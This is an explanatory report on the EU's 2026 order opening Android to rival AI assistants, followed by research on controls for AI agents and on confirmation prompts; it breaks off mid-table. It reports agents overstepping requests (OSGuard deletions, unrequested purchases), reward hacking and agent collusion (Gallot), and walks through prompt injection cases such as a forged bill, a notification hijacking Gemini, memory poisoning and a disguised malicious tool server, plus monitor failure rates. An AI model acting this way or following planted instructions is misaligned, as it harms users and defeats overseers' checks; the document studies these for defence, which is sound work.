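An assistant that can't open other apps is at a disadvantage however good its model is. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which explains the order, describes voice activation, actions in other apps and knowledge of the user's context as almost exclusively available to Gemini. This affects the roughly 60% of Europe's mobile users who have Android phones. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that a gap at any single stage is enough to make fair competition unrealistic. For example, a rival that can read a bill and pay it will still lose to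 Gemini if users can't activate it as easily.

When a vendor cites safety, unfair treatment is hard to prove. If Google denies a rival agent access because the agent resists prompt injection poorly, the refusal may be right, but it also protects Gemini, and outsiders can't tell which reason counted for more. Google's staff could judge a rival unfairly without being dishonest, since people tend to trust safeguards they built themselves. In a 2025 decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones, the European Commission refused to accept lack of trust as a justification. It called trust "a subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control", according to Wolters Kluwer.

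The argument is only that someone other than a competitor should be able to check the reasons for keeping rival assistants out, whether or not those assistants are safe.

Critics reply that rivals' assistants already get access. The think tank ITIF points out in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) that Samsung preloads Perplexity's assistant and lets users wake it by voice. But Perplexity needed a deal with Samsung, and a small company with a very secure assistant would still be shut out if it had nothing to offer Samsung.

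The Commission also wants to act early. Ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce remedies, as Bruegel (2026) notes, and by then most people may have settled on one assistant. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead sets obligations in advance for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires Google to give other companies free access to the Android features that its own services use.

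### Eleven features

The decision of 16 July 2026 applies this obligation to eleven features. It is legally binding but carries no fine. If Google ignores it, the Commission can open a separate case and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

| Feature | What it lets an assistant do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Screen automation | Operate other apps on a virtual display | Yes |
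| Structured on-device integration | Call functions that apps publish | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings and control media | Yes |
| Centralised access to app data | Search data that apps have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions based on the screen, location and other context | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive a continuous stream from the microphone, camera, speakers and screen | No |
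| Always-on hotword detection | Respond to a wake word, even with the display off | No |
| Home-button invocation | Open when the user holds the home button | No |
| System-level on-device models | Use models already on the phone | No |
| On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

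With these features, a rival could find the electricity bill in Gmail and pay it through the bank's app. It could search Gmail because the decision requires Google to open several of its own apps to structured calls. The user would have to consent to each feature. Google has to provide all this free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers.

The line between the two groups doesn't match the risks very well. An uncertified app can't use ambient data to press "Pay", but with the user's consent it can watch the screen continuously, so it may see the bank balance, private messages and any security code that appears. The Hacker News reports that, under the published measures, Google can require safeguards such as encryption and process isolation for these six features but cannot decide who can request them. If Google thinks one of them needs certification, it can give its reasons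 to the Commission, which may move the feature to the restricted list.

Other apps get only a limited right to refuse. They choose which functions and stored data to share, and they can hide sensitive views, such as a bank's payment page or Signal's conversations, from an assistant that uses screen automation. The decision also allows, but doesn't require, Google to let apps block automation on some of their pages. China's industry ministry requires an app's consent, while the European measures mostly let Google and the user decide.

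### How an assistant gets certified

For the five restricted features, Google must set up a Qualified AI Assistant Programme. A developer can apply to Google or to a Trusted Certification Authority, an outside organization that Google has approved as a certifier. The assessment must finish within four weeks. If an outside certifier passes the assistant, Google must accept the result without adding conditions.

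The Hacker News lists four things that the security test may cover:

- whether the assistant checks with the user again before a sensitive or irreversible action
- whether it keeps accidental disclosure of data to a minimum
- whether it meets basic security standards for mobile apps
- whether its developer has hardened it against attacks that would override what the user wants

Google can't add commercial requirements, and it needs the Commission's agreement to test for anything else.

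These are sensible tests for a bill-paying assistant. The first should make the assistant ask before it sends money, and the last covers a forged bill with a thief's account number. But no assistant resists every planted instruction, so somebody has to decide how many failures are acceptable. A strict certifier and a lenient one could read the measures' standard, "adequately hardened", very differently, and Google gets to propose the details.

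Google also has some power over the certifiers. It writes the terms of their programme and can withdraw a certifier's approval, but the terms must be reasonable and non-discriminatory, and Google must clear changes with the Commission two months ahead. Sources disagree on whether Google can also revoke an assistant's certificate. Wolters Kluwer lists revocation among Google's powers, while The Hacker News reports that Google can remove a certifier but not the certificates that certifier has issued. The second reading fits better with Google's complaint that outside certifiers could admit apps without its oversight.

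### Suspension and the user's override

Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant only if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that can cause severe and immediate harm to users. Google must give the evidence to the Commission and the certifiers, and a developer who appeals must get an answer within a month.

Secretly selling users' messages would clearly count as a harmful practice. A newly discovered security flaw is harder to classify. Suppose researchers show that a particular forged bill hijacks a certified assistant nearly every time, but no thief has used it yet. The developer has made a mistake, which isn't obviously a harmful practice. Google's security staff would want to cut off the assistant's access to banking apps immediately, but they might first have to decide whether the rule allows it.

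Paragraph 135 of the measures also requires Google to let users waive certification for a particular assistant on a particular device, and Google can't hide the option in Android's developer settings. A user could then let an uncertified assistant operate their banking app.

The override is based on the view that informed owners should decide for themselves. It is also a check on the certification programme, because if Google or a certifier rejects a good assistant for a bad reason, its developer can still offer it to people willing to take the risk. Hobbyists who write their own agents don't have to apply to anyone.

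Google must publish draft terms for the programme by 1 February 2027. By 1 May, it must publish the final terms and start accepting applications. It must release the features in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It must also let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time, but not until Android 19, with a deadline of 1 August 2028.

### What changed after April

The Commission's draft, published on 27 April 2026, was much less favourable to Google. It had no restricted features and no certification programme. Google could verify apps only through neutral third parties, and only on its Play store. Most of the features were due by 1 January 2027, seven months earlier than in the final decision.

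*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from the think-tank network EPICENTER, had proposed open access at the level of ordinary apps, with security certification for deeper system access. The final decision is closer to this proposal than the draft was, although EPICENTER wanted to tie certification to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and the override conflicts with the proposal.

Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission conceded too much. The five restricted features are almost exactly the ones that matter most to a rival, because they let an assistant learn about the user's situation and act on it. A competing assistant can't match Gemini at either until it passes certification or its users find the override. Wolters Kluwer also thinks the Commission contradicted its 2025 decision on iPhones, in which it said that a gatekeeper couldn't choose who benefits from access. It thinks the most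 likely explanation is that the Commission considers agents riskier than headphones and smartwatches. That seems a good reason for different rules, since a hijacked agent, unlike hijacked headphones, could empty a bank account.

Its criticism of enforcement is harder to answer. A regulator can test whether a rival's app may call an Android function by trying the call, but it has no similar test for whether Google judged an assistant's defences fairly. The April draft would have made all of Google's progress reports public so that competitors could spot problems and complain. The final decision guarantees a public version only of the final report on each feature, which leaves more of the checking to the Commission's staff.

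### Google's reply

Google published its main response, *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, on 5 August. In it, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) acknowledge some progress since the draft but argue that a qualification process without strong enforcement is "mere security theater". They want Google and the phone makers to keep the final say over approving, suspending and revoking agents, with outside certifiers advising them. They say the vendor has the best information about current attacks, receives technical data from the devices and is accountable to users. They add that standards for securing agents are still at an early stage.

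The case for a power to revoke access is strong. A certificate describes an assistant as it was when it was tested, but most assistants depend on models that run on their developers' servers. The developer can replace the model without changing the app on the phone, and the new model may be easier to fool. Google would probably notice an attack across millions of phones sooner than an outside certifier would.

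That is a reason to let Google act quickly, but not to give it the final decision. A short emergency suspension would deal with most of the danger, even if it lapsed unless an outside body confirmed it.

Kleidermacher and Liderman call loopholes like the override "a gift to scammers". Criminals already run a phone scam that uses accessibility permissions, and it would work here too if the caller persuaded the victim to install an "account protection assistant" and waive the certification requirement. The override could reopen a route that Google is closing. Kleidermacher and Liderman also quote a security specialist who worries about consent fatigue, people's tendency to approve requests without reading them when they get too many.

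Google could guard against misuse of the override without hiding it, for example by blocking it during calls with unknown contacts, as Android already does for accessibility access. The decision forbids unnecessary friction but allows strictly necessary security measures, so Google would have to show evidence that the block was needed. Its post cites an estimate that people lost $442 billion to scams in one year, but that figure doesn't show how much fraud would use the override.

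Twelve outside security specialists signed Google's post. Several work for testing and certification companies, such as DEKRA and TrustCB. They know the subject well, but their employers could gain business from stricter certification.

Google's record with Gemini supports its warnings about agents more than its claim that it should decide which ones get access. The Hacker News reports that the security company SafeBreach hijacked one of Gemini's Android agents with text in a notification, without any malicious app on the phone. Planted instructions are therefore a real danger, and Gemini was vulnerable to them even though it is Google's own product. Google could fix Gemini itself, and did so on its servers in November 2025. When a rival's assistant has such a flaw, Google can only suspend it or wait for its developer to fix it.

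### What Google keeps and what it loses

| Safety power | What the decision leaves Google |
|---|---|
| Asking for the user's consent | Keeps it, on the same terms as for its own services |
| Isolating processes and requiring encryption | Keeps it, if its own services follow the same rules |
| Setting the security test | Keeps it for five features, within limits |
| Deciding who passes | Shares it with outside certifiers |
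| Cutting off a certified assistant | Can suspend it temporarily, with evidence |
| Keeping uncertified assistants out | Loses it when the user chooses the override |
| Choosing who may use the other six features | Loses it, unless the Commission restricts a feature |

The Hacker News reports that the same conditions apply to Gemini. Google can't hold other companies to stricter security rules than its own services follow, so if it wants rivals to get the user's approval before every payment, Gemini has to do the same. This gives Google a fair way to raise standards.

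Equal treatment can also spread weak protections. Google's own services currently reach the phone's sensors with fewer consent steps and privacy indicators than other companies' apps, according to The Hacker News. Under the decision, rivals get the same lighter treatment unless Google makes its own services' consent requests clearer. An app from an unknown developer could then listen through the microphone after a prompt that Google designed for its own services.

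Google could also comply by giving Gemini less access. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026) suggests that Google might reduce Gemini in the EU to the privileges of an ordinary app, or remove the built-in version. Gemini and its rivals would then have equally limited access. This would reduce the damage a hijacked assistant could do, but Europeans who wanted an agent to pay their bills would be worse off.

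### Apple's Trusted System Agent

Apple has kept its new assistant, Siri AI, off European iPhones. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that EU regulators wanted it to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a device, with the ability to act without the user's continuing oversight. EU users can still have Siri AI on the Mac, whose operating system the Commission has not designated under the DMA.

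Apple says it proposed an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU first and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. The intermediary could be a good place for safety checks. For example, if a rival assistant asked it to pay £80 to the electricity company, it could confirm the payee with the user before passing the request to the bank's app. But Apple would presumably control the intermediary, and could make it slow or leave out functions that rivals need.

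The European Commission and Apple disagree about how much Apple proposed. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* states that Apple offered no concrete proposal that would comply, beyond asking for an exemption of 18 months or more. It adds that such an exemption would be illegal and might entrench Apple in a new market. Pixel Envy's *Apple’s ‘Trusted System Agent’ Proposal Has Not Actually Been Built* reports that an unnamed Commission official told the Financial Times the agent was only a general concept. Gruber (2026) reports that Apple told journalists its proposal was quite detailed, and finds Apple more credible because it spoke on the record. But the Commission's Q&A is also on the record, and outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the proposal.

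Gruber is more convincing when he argues that Apple doesn't want to spend up to two years building a complex system just for the EU, only to learn at the end that the Commission won't accept it. The Commission worries that by then Siri AI would have had 18 months without equal competition on the iPhone. An agreed design with fixed deadlines would partly address both concerns, and Google got roughly that in July.

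The Android decision also weakens Apple's description of what the EU demands. Apple made its statement in June, when only the April draft was public. A month later the Commission let Google require certification for the most sensitive features, and Apple could ask for something similar. Apple would still object to the override, since it has never let iPhone users grant another app this kind of control.

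Apple softened its tone in October, saying it was working constructively with the EU, according to mobiFlip's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* reported that Apple began letting developers connect their apps to Siri AI in early November, but that there was still no agreement or launch date for iPhones in the EU.

### The appeal

Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September to annul the Android decision in full or in part. The case, T-639/26, was still under appeal in early December, according to Digital Policy Alert. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director of competition, said the order would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*.

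The law firm Macfarlanes expects Google to argue that opening the system to other assistants would create vulnerabilities and make phones work less smoothly. In *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), the firm says that if the court accepts security as a reason to overturn the measures, other gatekeepers will find it easier to resist detailed orders of this kind. It also says a ruling for Google against the Commission would be unprecedented.

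Google has also asked the court for a temporary suspension, but according to press reports the request covers only a separate order to share search data. The Android deadlines therefore still apply, and Google must publish its draft certification terms by 1 February, almost certainly before the court rules on the appeal.

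## The case for controls above the operating system

Certification can determine which assistants may operate a banking app, but a certified assistant can still pay the wrong account. Some security researchers argue that better operating-system permissions won't solve this, because an operating system checks operations and the danger often lies in their purpose. Sending an email is the same permitted operation whether the user requested it or a hidden instruction triggered it. These researchers want more controls in a layer above the operating system, where software can compare what an agent is about to do with what the user wanted.

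### Two payments with the same permissions

Suppose an agent pays a user's electricity bill on two occasions, with the same request from the user and the same permissions. The first bill is genuine, but the second is a copy sent by a thief with a notice of new bank details.

| Step | What the operating system can observe | Difference between the two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bill | The agent opens an approved mail app | None |
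| Read the bill | Encrypted traffic to the model's provider | None that the system can read |
| Open the bank's app | The agent opens an approved banking app | None |
| Enter the account number | Eight typed digits | The digits |
| Press "Pay" | A click at a pair of coordinates | None |
| Send the payment | Encrypted traffic to the bank | None that the system can read |

The two payments differ only in the account number. The operating system cannot tell which number is right, because the user's request went to the harness and the electricity company's real account number is in the bank's records of earlier payments. Tighter permissions wouldn't help, because any rule about files, apps and clicks that blocked the second payment would also block the first.

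*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives more examples. A tool's reply that contains a planted instruction is properly formatted data, so it breaks no rule about system calls. An agent that passes a job to a second agent with more access looks like one program communicating with another. The paper compares operating-system controls to a network filter that checks where traffic is going but can't detect SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. That weakness led to firewalls that inspect web requests.

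Whether an action is right can also depend on the request. Deleting a file is fine if the user named it but risky if the agent picked it. If the operating system always allows deletion, an agent can destroy something important, but if it never does, the agent can't tidy a folder.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage when the user's request is honest and nobody has planted instructions. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) turned 40 OSWorld tasks that an agent could already complete into 45 tasks with a hazard, changing only the computer and not the user's instruction. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history. The researchers added other sites to the browsing history, so an agent that wiped everything would complete the task but also delete records the user hadn't mentioned. Every task had a safe solution, and the researchers judged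 the result by checking the state of the machine, such as whether other files were still intact.

The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely. In the other 17 (37.8%), it did what the user asked but broke at least one safety condition. It did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something. The operating system allowed all of these actions because the agent had the permissions it needed.

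The experiment shows that an agent can be capable of a task and still do it harmfully without exceeding its permissions. The figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because the researchers put a trap in every task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also well behind the models available in late 2026.

### Permissions for individual tools

The most modest remedy would apply a phone's permission model to the tools agents call. Many of these tools come from Model Context Protocol servers, which typically run as ordinary programs with all the rights of the user's account. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious server presented as a tool for looking up places on Google Maps. Its code builds a different internet address from a list of numbers, which someone skimming the code could easily miss, and contacts that address instead of Google's.

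AgentBound requires each server to come with a manifest, a short file that lists what the server needs, as Android apps do. The list draws on 18 capabilities, such as reading files, running commands and capturing the screen. The researchers based these on Android's permissions and adapted them for desktop computers by comparing them with Apple's TCC. When an agent uses a server, the user narrows each capability, for example to one folder or web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that can reach only what the user approved. The maps server could reach only Google's address.

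Thousands of servers need these manifests, so the researchers had language models draft them from the servers' source code. One model wrote five versions, and a stronger model merged them. The researchers produced manifests for 296 popular servers for about $99 and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. According to the developers who replied, 80.9% needed no changes. AgentBound blocked most of the attacks from several malicious servers and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

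AgentBound gives tools narrower permissions than the user's account has, but Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control doesn't stop misuse within the permissions granted. A payment tool, for example, has to be able to contact the bank, and its manifest would let it do so no matter who was going to receive the money.

### Rules that depend on the request

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, which is designed to make permission depend on the reason for an action. A CSAgent policy lists the intents a user might have for each function in an app, and the rules for each intent. For example, if the agent uses "send email" to write a new message, the user must have specified the recipient. If it uses the same function to reply automatically, the reply must not contain sensitive information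 or go to an address on the spam list.

Let $P(i)$ be the set of rules for intent $i$, and let $C$ be the current values that the rules refer to, such as the recipient or the user's spending limit. CSAgent allows the function only if every rule holds:

$$\forall r \in P(i):\ \mathrm{validate}(r, C) = \mathrm{true}$$

Harmless functions, such as reading the clock, don't need rules. The most dangerous ones, such as resetting the system, always need the user's approval.

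A bank could write a policy like this for its payment function:

| Intent | Rules |
|---|---|
| Pay a regular bill | The account is on the user's list of saved payees, and the amount is below the user's limit |
| Pay someone new | The user's request includes the account number |

The rules would block payment of the forged bill under either intent, because the thief's account isn't among the saved payees and the user never mentioned it. They would do so even if the model treated the notice as genuine, because they check the payment against the user's request and the saved payees.

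CSAgent uses a language model only once per request while the agent is running. The model reads the user's request to identify the intent, while the agent makes its own plan. The checks that follow are ordinary comparisons, which are fast and give the same answer every time.

CSAgent can also apply these rules to agents that click on the screen. It uses the click's position to find the button in the tree of on-screen elements, then looks up the function that the button triggers. Beforehand, a language model searches the app's source code for the code behind each button, and a program-analysis tool traces what that code does. This lets CSAgent interpret an injected click, which is only a pair of coordinates, but whoever prepares the policy needs access to the app's source code.

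The researchers compared CSAgent with a system in which a model writes the policy while the agent is working:

| Test set | How the agent acts | Attacks that succeed with policies written during the task | Attacks that succeed with CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | App functions | 4.82% | 1.97% |
| AgentBench | Shell commands | 1.00% | 0.11% |
| AndroidWorld | Screen | 5.09% | 1.21% |

Without protection, 47.18% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent blocked 99.36% of attacks overall. That figure uses a geometric mean, which puts the failure rate at 0.64%, compared with about 1.1% for the ordinary average. The AgentDojo result is the most informative because that benchmark includes ready-made prompt injections. For the other two benchmarks, the researchers paired users' requests with actions that didn't match them and tested whether CSAgent detected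 the mismatch.

CSAgent's protection made agents considerably less useful in AgentDojo. Under attack, an unprotected agent completed 53.75% of the tasks that users had set, while a protected agent completed 35.48%. On tasks in the workplace chat app Slack, the figure fell from 64.76% to 18.10%. Many of these tasks depended on information from emails or web pages, which the researchers had marked as untrusted. Paying a bill that arrives by email also depends on such information. The researchers ended each task at the first refusal, so a real agent, which could ask the user and carry on, should do better. They also marked local files as trusted, so a forged bill would have counted as trustworthy once the user had saved it to the Downloads folder.

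### One payment by several routes

A good rule for the bank's payment function does little if the agent can pay another way. If the function blocks payments to new accounts, a hijacked agent could try the bank's ordinary payment screen or run a script that contacts the bank's server directly. Operating systems check these routes separately, which is why Android has one switch for screen automation and another for app functions.

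Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose authorizing the effect of an action, whichever route the agent takes. For the electricity bill, their protocol would work like this:

1. Whoever sets up the agent lists every route by which it can make a payment, and confirms that each one passes through a checkpoint before it reaches the bank.
2. The system translates each request into a standard description, which includes who is acting, the operation, the recipient, the amount and the purpose. A click on "Pay", a typed command and a function call all become a payment of £80 to a particular account, so they all get the same decision.
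3. If the decision is yes, the system issues a single-use ticket for that payment by that route.
4. Immediately before the payment, the system translates the request again and compares it with the ticket. If the recipient, the amount or the relevant records have changed, it refuses.
5. The bank returns a receipt. If the receipt doesn't arrive, the system records the outcome as unknown.

An agent that switches from the payment screen to the app function has to get a new ticket, even though the decision will be the same. The two routes may fill in missing details differently. For example, one might pay immediately by default and the other at the end of the month.

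The last step keeps the agent from paying twice by mistake. Suppose the connection drops just after the bank has sent the money. The agent hasn't received a confirmation, so it tries again by another route. Both attempts belong to the same request, so the protocol blocks the second payment.

The protocol also keeps a history of the agent's actions. If an agent reads a confidential document through one route and then sends it to an outsider through another, the system treats the two steps together as a disclosure and can block the second, even if it would have allowed either step alone.

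Zhu and Wang tested a reference version of the protocol with 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, or 60 routes in total. They ran 1,732 scenarios on each of two simulated systems, and an independent checker accepted every result. The checker also caught all 26 errors they introduced on purpose. This is good evidence that the protocol follows its specification, but the tests used scripted actions rather than a live agent looking for a way around it.

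The first step would be the hardest on a personal computer. The protocol covers only the routes on its list and can't detect missing ones. A company might be able to list every route to its payroll system, but a home computer with a shell and a browser offers too many ways to reach a website to list them all. The protocol also doesn't determine what the user intended, so it needs another source for the correct account number.

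### Where the account number came from

Another approach is to track the source of each piece of information. Zou and colleagues propose labelling emails, web pages and other outside content before the model reads it. The label stays attached when the agent saves the content to memory.

An attack through an agent's memory can take effect long after the agent has read the planted text. Suppose an agent reads a forged bill in November and saves a note that the electricity company has a new account number. December's bill is genuine, but the agent pays the thief because it relies on its saved note. If the note carried a label marking it as untrusted, the system could still refuse to use it for a payment in December.

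AgentKernel is a design for a complete layer between agents and the ordinary operating system, and memory is only one part of it. Agents would also have cryptographic identities, so an agent given a job by another agent could verify who had authorized the job. At the lowest level, AgentKernel would compare each tool's permissions with the system calls made by the tool and any programs it starts, so the ordinary kernel would still do the final enforcement. Zou and colleagues support the design with a security analysis and a comparison with existing products, but neither shows how many attacks it would stop in practice.

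Microsoft's toolkit for building agents includes FIDES, a simpler form of labelling that marks each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and records how confidential it is. Microsoft argues that most agents instead rely on a warning in the model's instructions or a handwritten list of permitted actions, and that both can fail without anyone noticing. However, FIDES is an add-on to the agent's own software, and Zou and colleagues criticize this arrangement in other products because it leaves the controls open to tampering.

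Even with labels, someone has to judge how an agent may use untrusted information. An electricity bill, for example, comes from outside, but the agent can't pay it without using information from it. A sensible rule might let the agent take the amount from the bill but not the account number. Someone would have to make a similar decision for every detail of every function that matters.

### Models that supervise other models

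Since nobody can write a rule for every situation, some companies use a second model to judge what an agent is doing. Microsoft announced such a system on 19 October 2026, along with Gallot's statement that frontier models cannot be trusted. Gallot's first reason, according to BusinessToday's *'AI models cannot be trusted'*, was that training models to get results often leads to reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers intended. The second was that models aren't optimized for an organization's norms. Gallot also warned that agents may "collaborate and collude with other agents" even if no attacker has compromised them.

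Gallot concluded that security software should increasingly check why an agent is doing something and whether the action fits the original task. In the bill example, an operating system can't be used to determine this. Gallot added that doing so will require more insight into the model than its inputs and outputs provide.

Microsoft's guardian agents are AI agents that monitor a company's other agents. They are supposed to check every action before it happens, Windows Central reports. They draw on a risk score that Microsoft's software updates continuously, based on what an agent can access, what it is trying to do and whether it seems to be drifting from its task. When the score rises, a guardian agent investigates why and recommends or applies restrictions.

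Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that processes expense claims, reads a document with suspicious instructions, and then tries to do something unrelated to expenses. The system could take away the agent's permission to approve claims but still let it review them. If the risk kept rising, the system could isolate or stop the agent. An ordinary file permission can't respond like this, because it stays the same whatever the agent has read.

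The main argument for using AI here is scale. A company may have thousands to hundreds of thousands of agents, and its security staff can't examine every alert, as Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) explains. People would still write the policies and decide which actions need their approval. By late November, Microsoft had made four of its agents for detecting and investigating threats generally available, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*.

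Putting models in charge of supervision is in tension with saying that no frontier model can be trusted. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*, Microsoft's answer is to surround the models with fixed controls that they can't change. These controls limit the damage a bad supervising model could do. If it can only tighten another agent's access, an attacker who fools it gains no access beyond what that agent already had. But that access may be enough, because an agent with access to a bank account can already send money.

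### The reply from below

People who prefer accounts, containers and virtual machines reply that those limits don't depend on anyone's judgement. A supervisor that judges purposes can be wrong, and the OSGuard experiments measure how often this happens.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan asked several models to classify an agent's next action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, given the user's instruction, a screenshot and the accessibility tree. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreed with human judges on 79.9% of 324 actions. On the 58 actions from tasks with hidden hazards, it was right only half the time.

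The researchers then had Gemini supervise the agent on all 45 tasks. Gemini could block an action and explain why, and the agent then had two chances to propose a better one. The number of unsafe results fell only from 17 to 15. Gemini turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have ended safely. Newer models would probably do better, though the agents they supervise are improving too. Another supervisor, DeAction, scored 84% accuracy on its developers' own benchmark but only 58% on OSGuard, so a good score on one benchmark may not carry over to others.

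An attacker who puts a forged notice on the screen might mislead both the agent and a supervisor that reads the screen, especially if the two use similar models. CSAgent is better protected against this because the model that identifies the user's intent reads the user's request, not the notice.

Its weakness is the policies, which a language model drafts. Gong and colleagues had a model write policies for the same functions several times, on the setting that should make its output most consistent. The results had an average similarity of only 0.76, where 1 means identical. The versions mostly had the same structure but differed in what they required, where the similarity was 0.60. Gong and colleagues therefore have policies written in advance, so that developers can review and correct them. They also compare a complete and correct policy to bug-free software, which nobody expects.

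The paper includes a proof that CSAgent never carries out an unsafe action, meaning one that violates the policy. The proof therefore shows only that CSAgent enforces the rules it has. If the bank forgot to require a saved payee, the payment to the thief would count as safe.

Writing the rules would also take more work than setting up a container for the same agent, which might need only a list of three folders. CSAgent needed an average of about 150 policies per app in the AndroidWorld tests. At that rate, a phone with 80 apps would need 12,000 policies, and developers would have to revise them as the apps changed.

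Even a carefully written policy will sometimes block a legitimate payment. Electricity companies occasionally change banks, and a rule that accepts only saved payees would block a payment based on a genuine notice of the change as well as one based on a forgery. CSAgent can then ask the user, who has to work out whether the notice is genuine.

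## Do confirmation prompts stop harmful actions?

Most controls on agents leave the hard cases to the user. CSAgent prompts the user about payments its rules can't settle, macOS prompts before an app opens a protected folder, and Android can prompt before an assistant operates a banking app. The case for letting an informed user decide therefore depends on how people respond to confirmation prompts.

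Users answer some prompts once, to allow or refuse a permission such as access to all of a Mac's files. They answer before the agent has done anything, so they must imagine everything it might later do with the access. They answer other prompts to allow or refuse a single action, such as sending £80 to the electricity company. The details are available by then, but the users are busy with something else and may have already answered a dozen similar prompts.

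### Early Android and the weekly reminder

In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. Of the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know that the permissions existed. The survey also asked what three permissions allowed, and only 3% of people got all three right, though some of the answer choices were deliberately tricky.

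About a fifth of the laboratory participants knew about the warnings and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues hoped that this minority could protect other users by writing reviews. That might work for an app with a million users, but when an agent asks someone to confirm an electricity bill payment, only that person sees the prompt, so nobody else can review it.

Android now makes many of these requests when an app needs the permission, so the 2012 figures are mainly of historical interest for Android itself. But a user who grants an agent broad access today is in much the same position as those early users.

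Asking more often creates another problem, habituation, because people pay less attention to a warning the more they see it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate.

Apple met resistance in 2024 when test versions of macOS Sequoia asked users every week, and after every restart or logout, whether each app that could record the screen should keep that permission. Many ordinary apps need it, including Zoom and Slack. In *macOS 15 Sequoia’s Excessive Permissions Prompts Will Hurt Security*, a TidBITS writer admitted to clicking through the first prompts after reading only enough to find the right button.

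After complaints from developers, testers and the press, Apple switched to monthly reminders and stopped showing them after restarts, according to TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly*. Someone with ten apps that trigger these reminders would see 120 prompts a year instead of at least 520.

TidBITS still thought the reminders were a mistake, because a user who trusted an app last month has usually learned nothing new about it. It preferred the iPhone's occasional location reminders, which show how often an app has tracked the user and where. A similar reminder about an agent could show, for example, that it had opened the banking app 14 times in a month to pay one bill, which would give the user a reason to reconsider.

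### How users answer agents

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Another Anthropic article, *How we contain Claude across products*, put the figure at roughly 93%. Most requests are for routine commands that a careful user would also approve, so these figures don't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. That gap is better evidence of carelessness, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

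Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, and an interpreter can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks off.

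Asking users to approve too many single actions can lead them to grant a broader permission than they would have accepted at the start. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt hadn't given them enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorizes whatever code is in that file. Because the paper examined only reported failures, it doesn't show how often approval fails overall.

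For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may just be tired. An agent that learned from its user's clicks could therefore wrongly infer that the user consented to the actions.

### Experiments with harmful requests

Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

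A model that checked the same commands blocked 89%. These commands were obviously harmful, unlike the hidden hazards in OSGuard, where a supervising model helped little. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with this model. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with habituation.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of controlling the assistant:

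| Method of control | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
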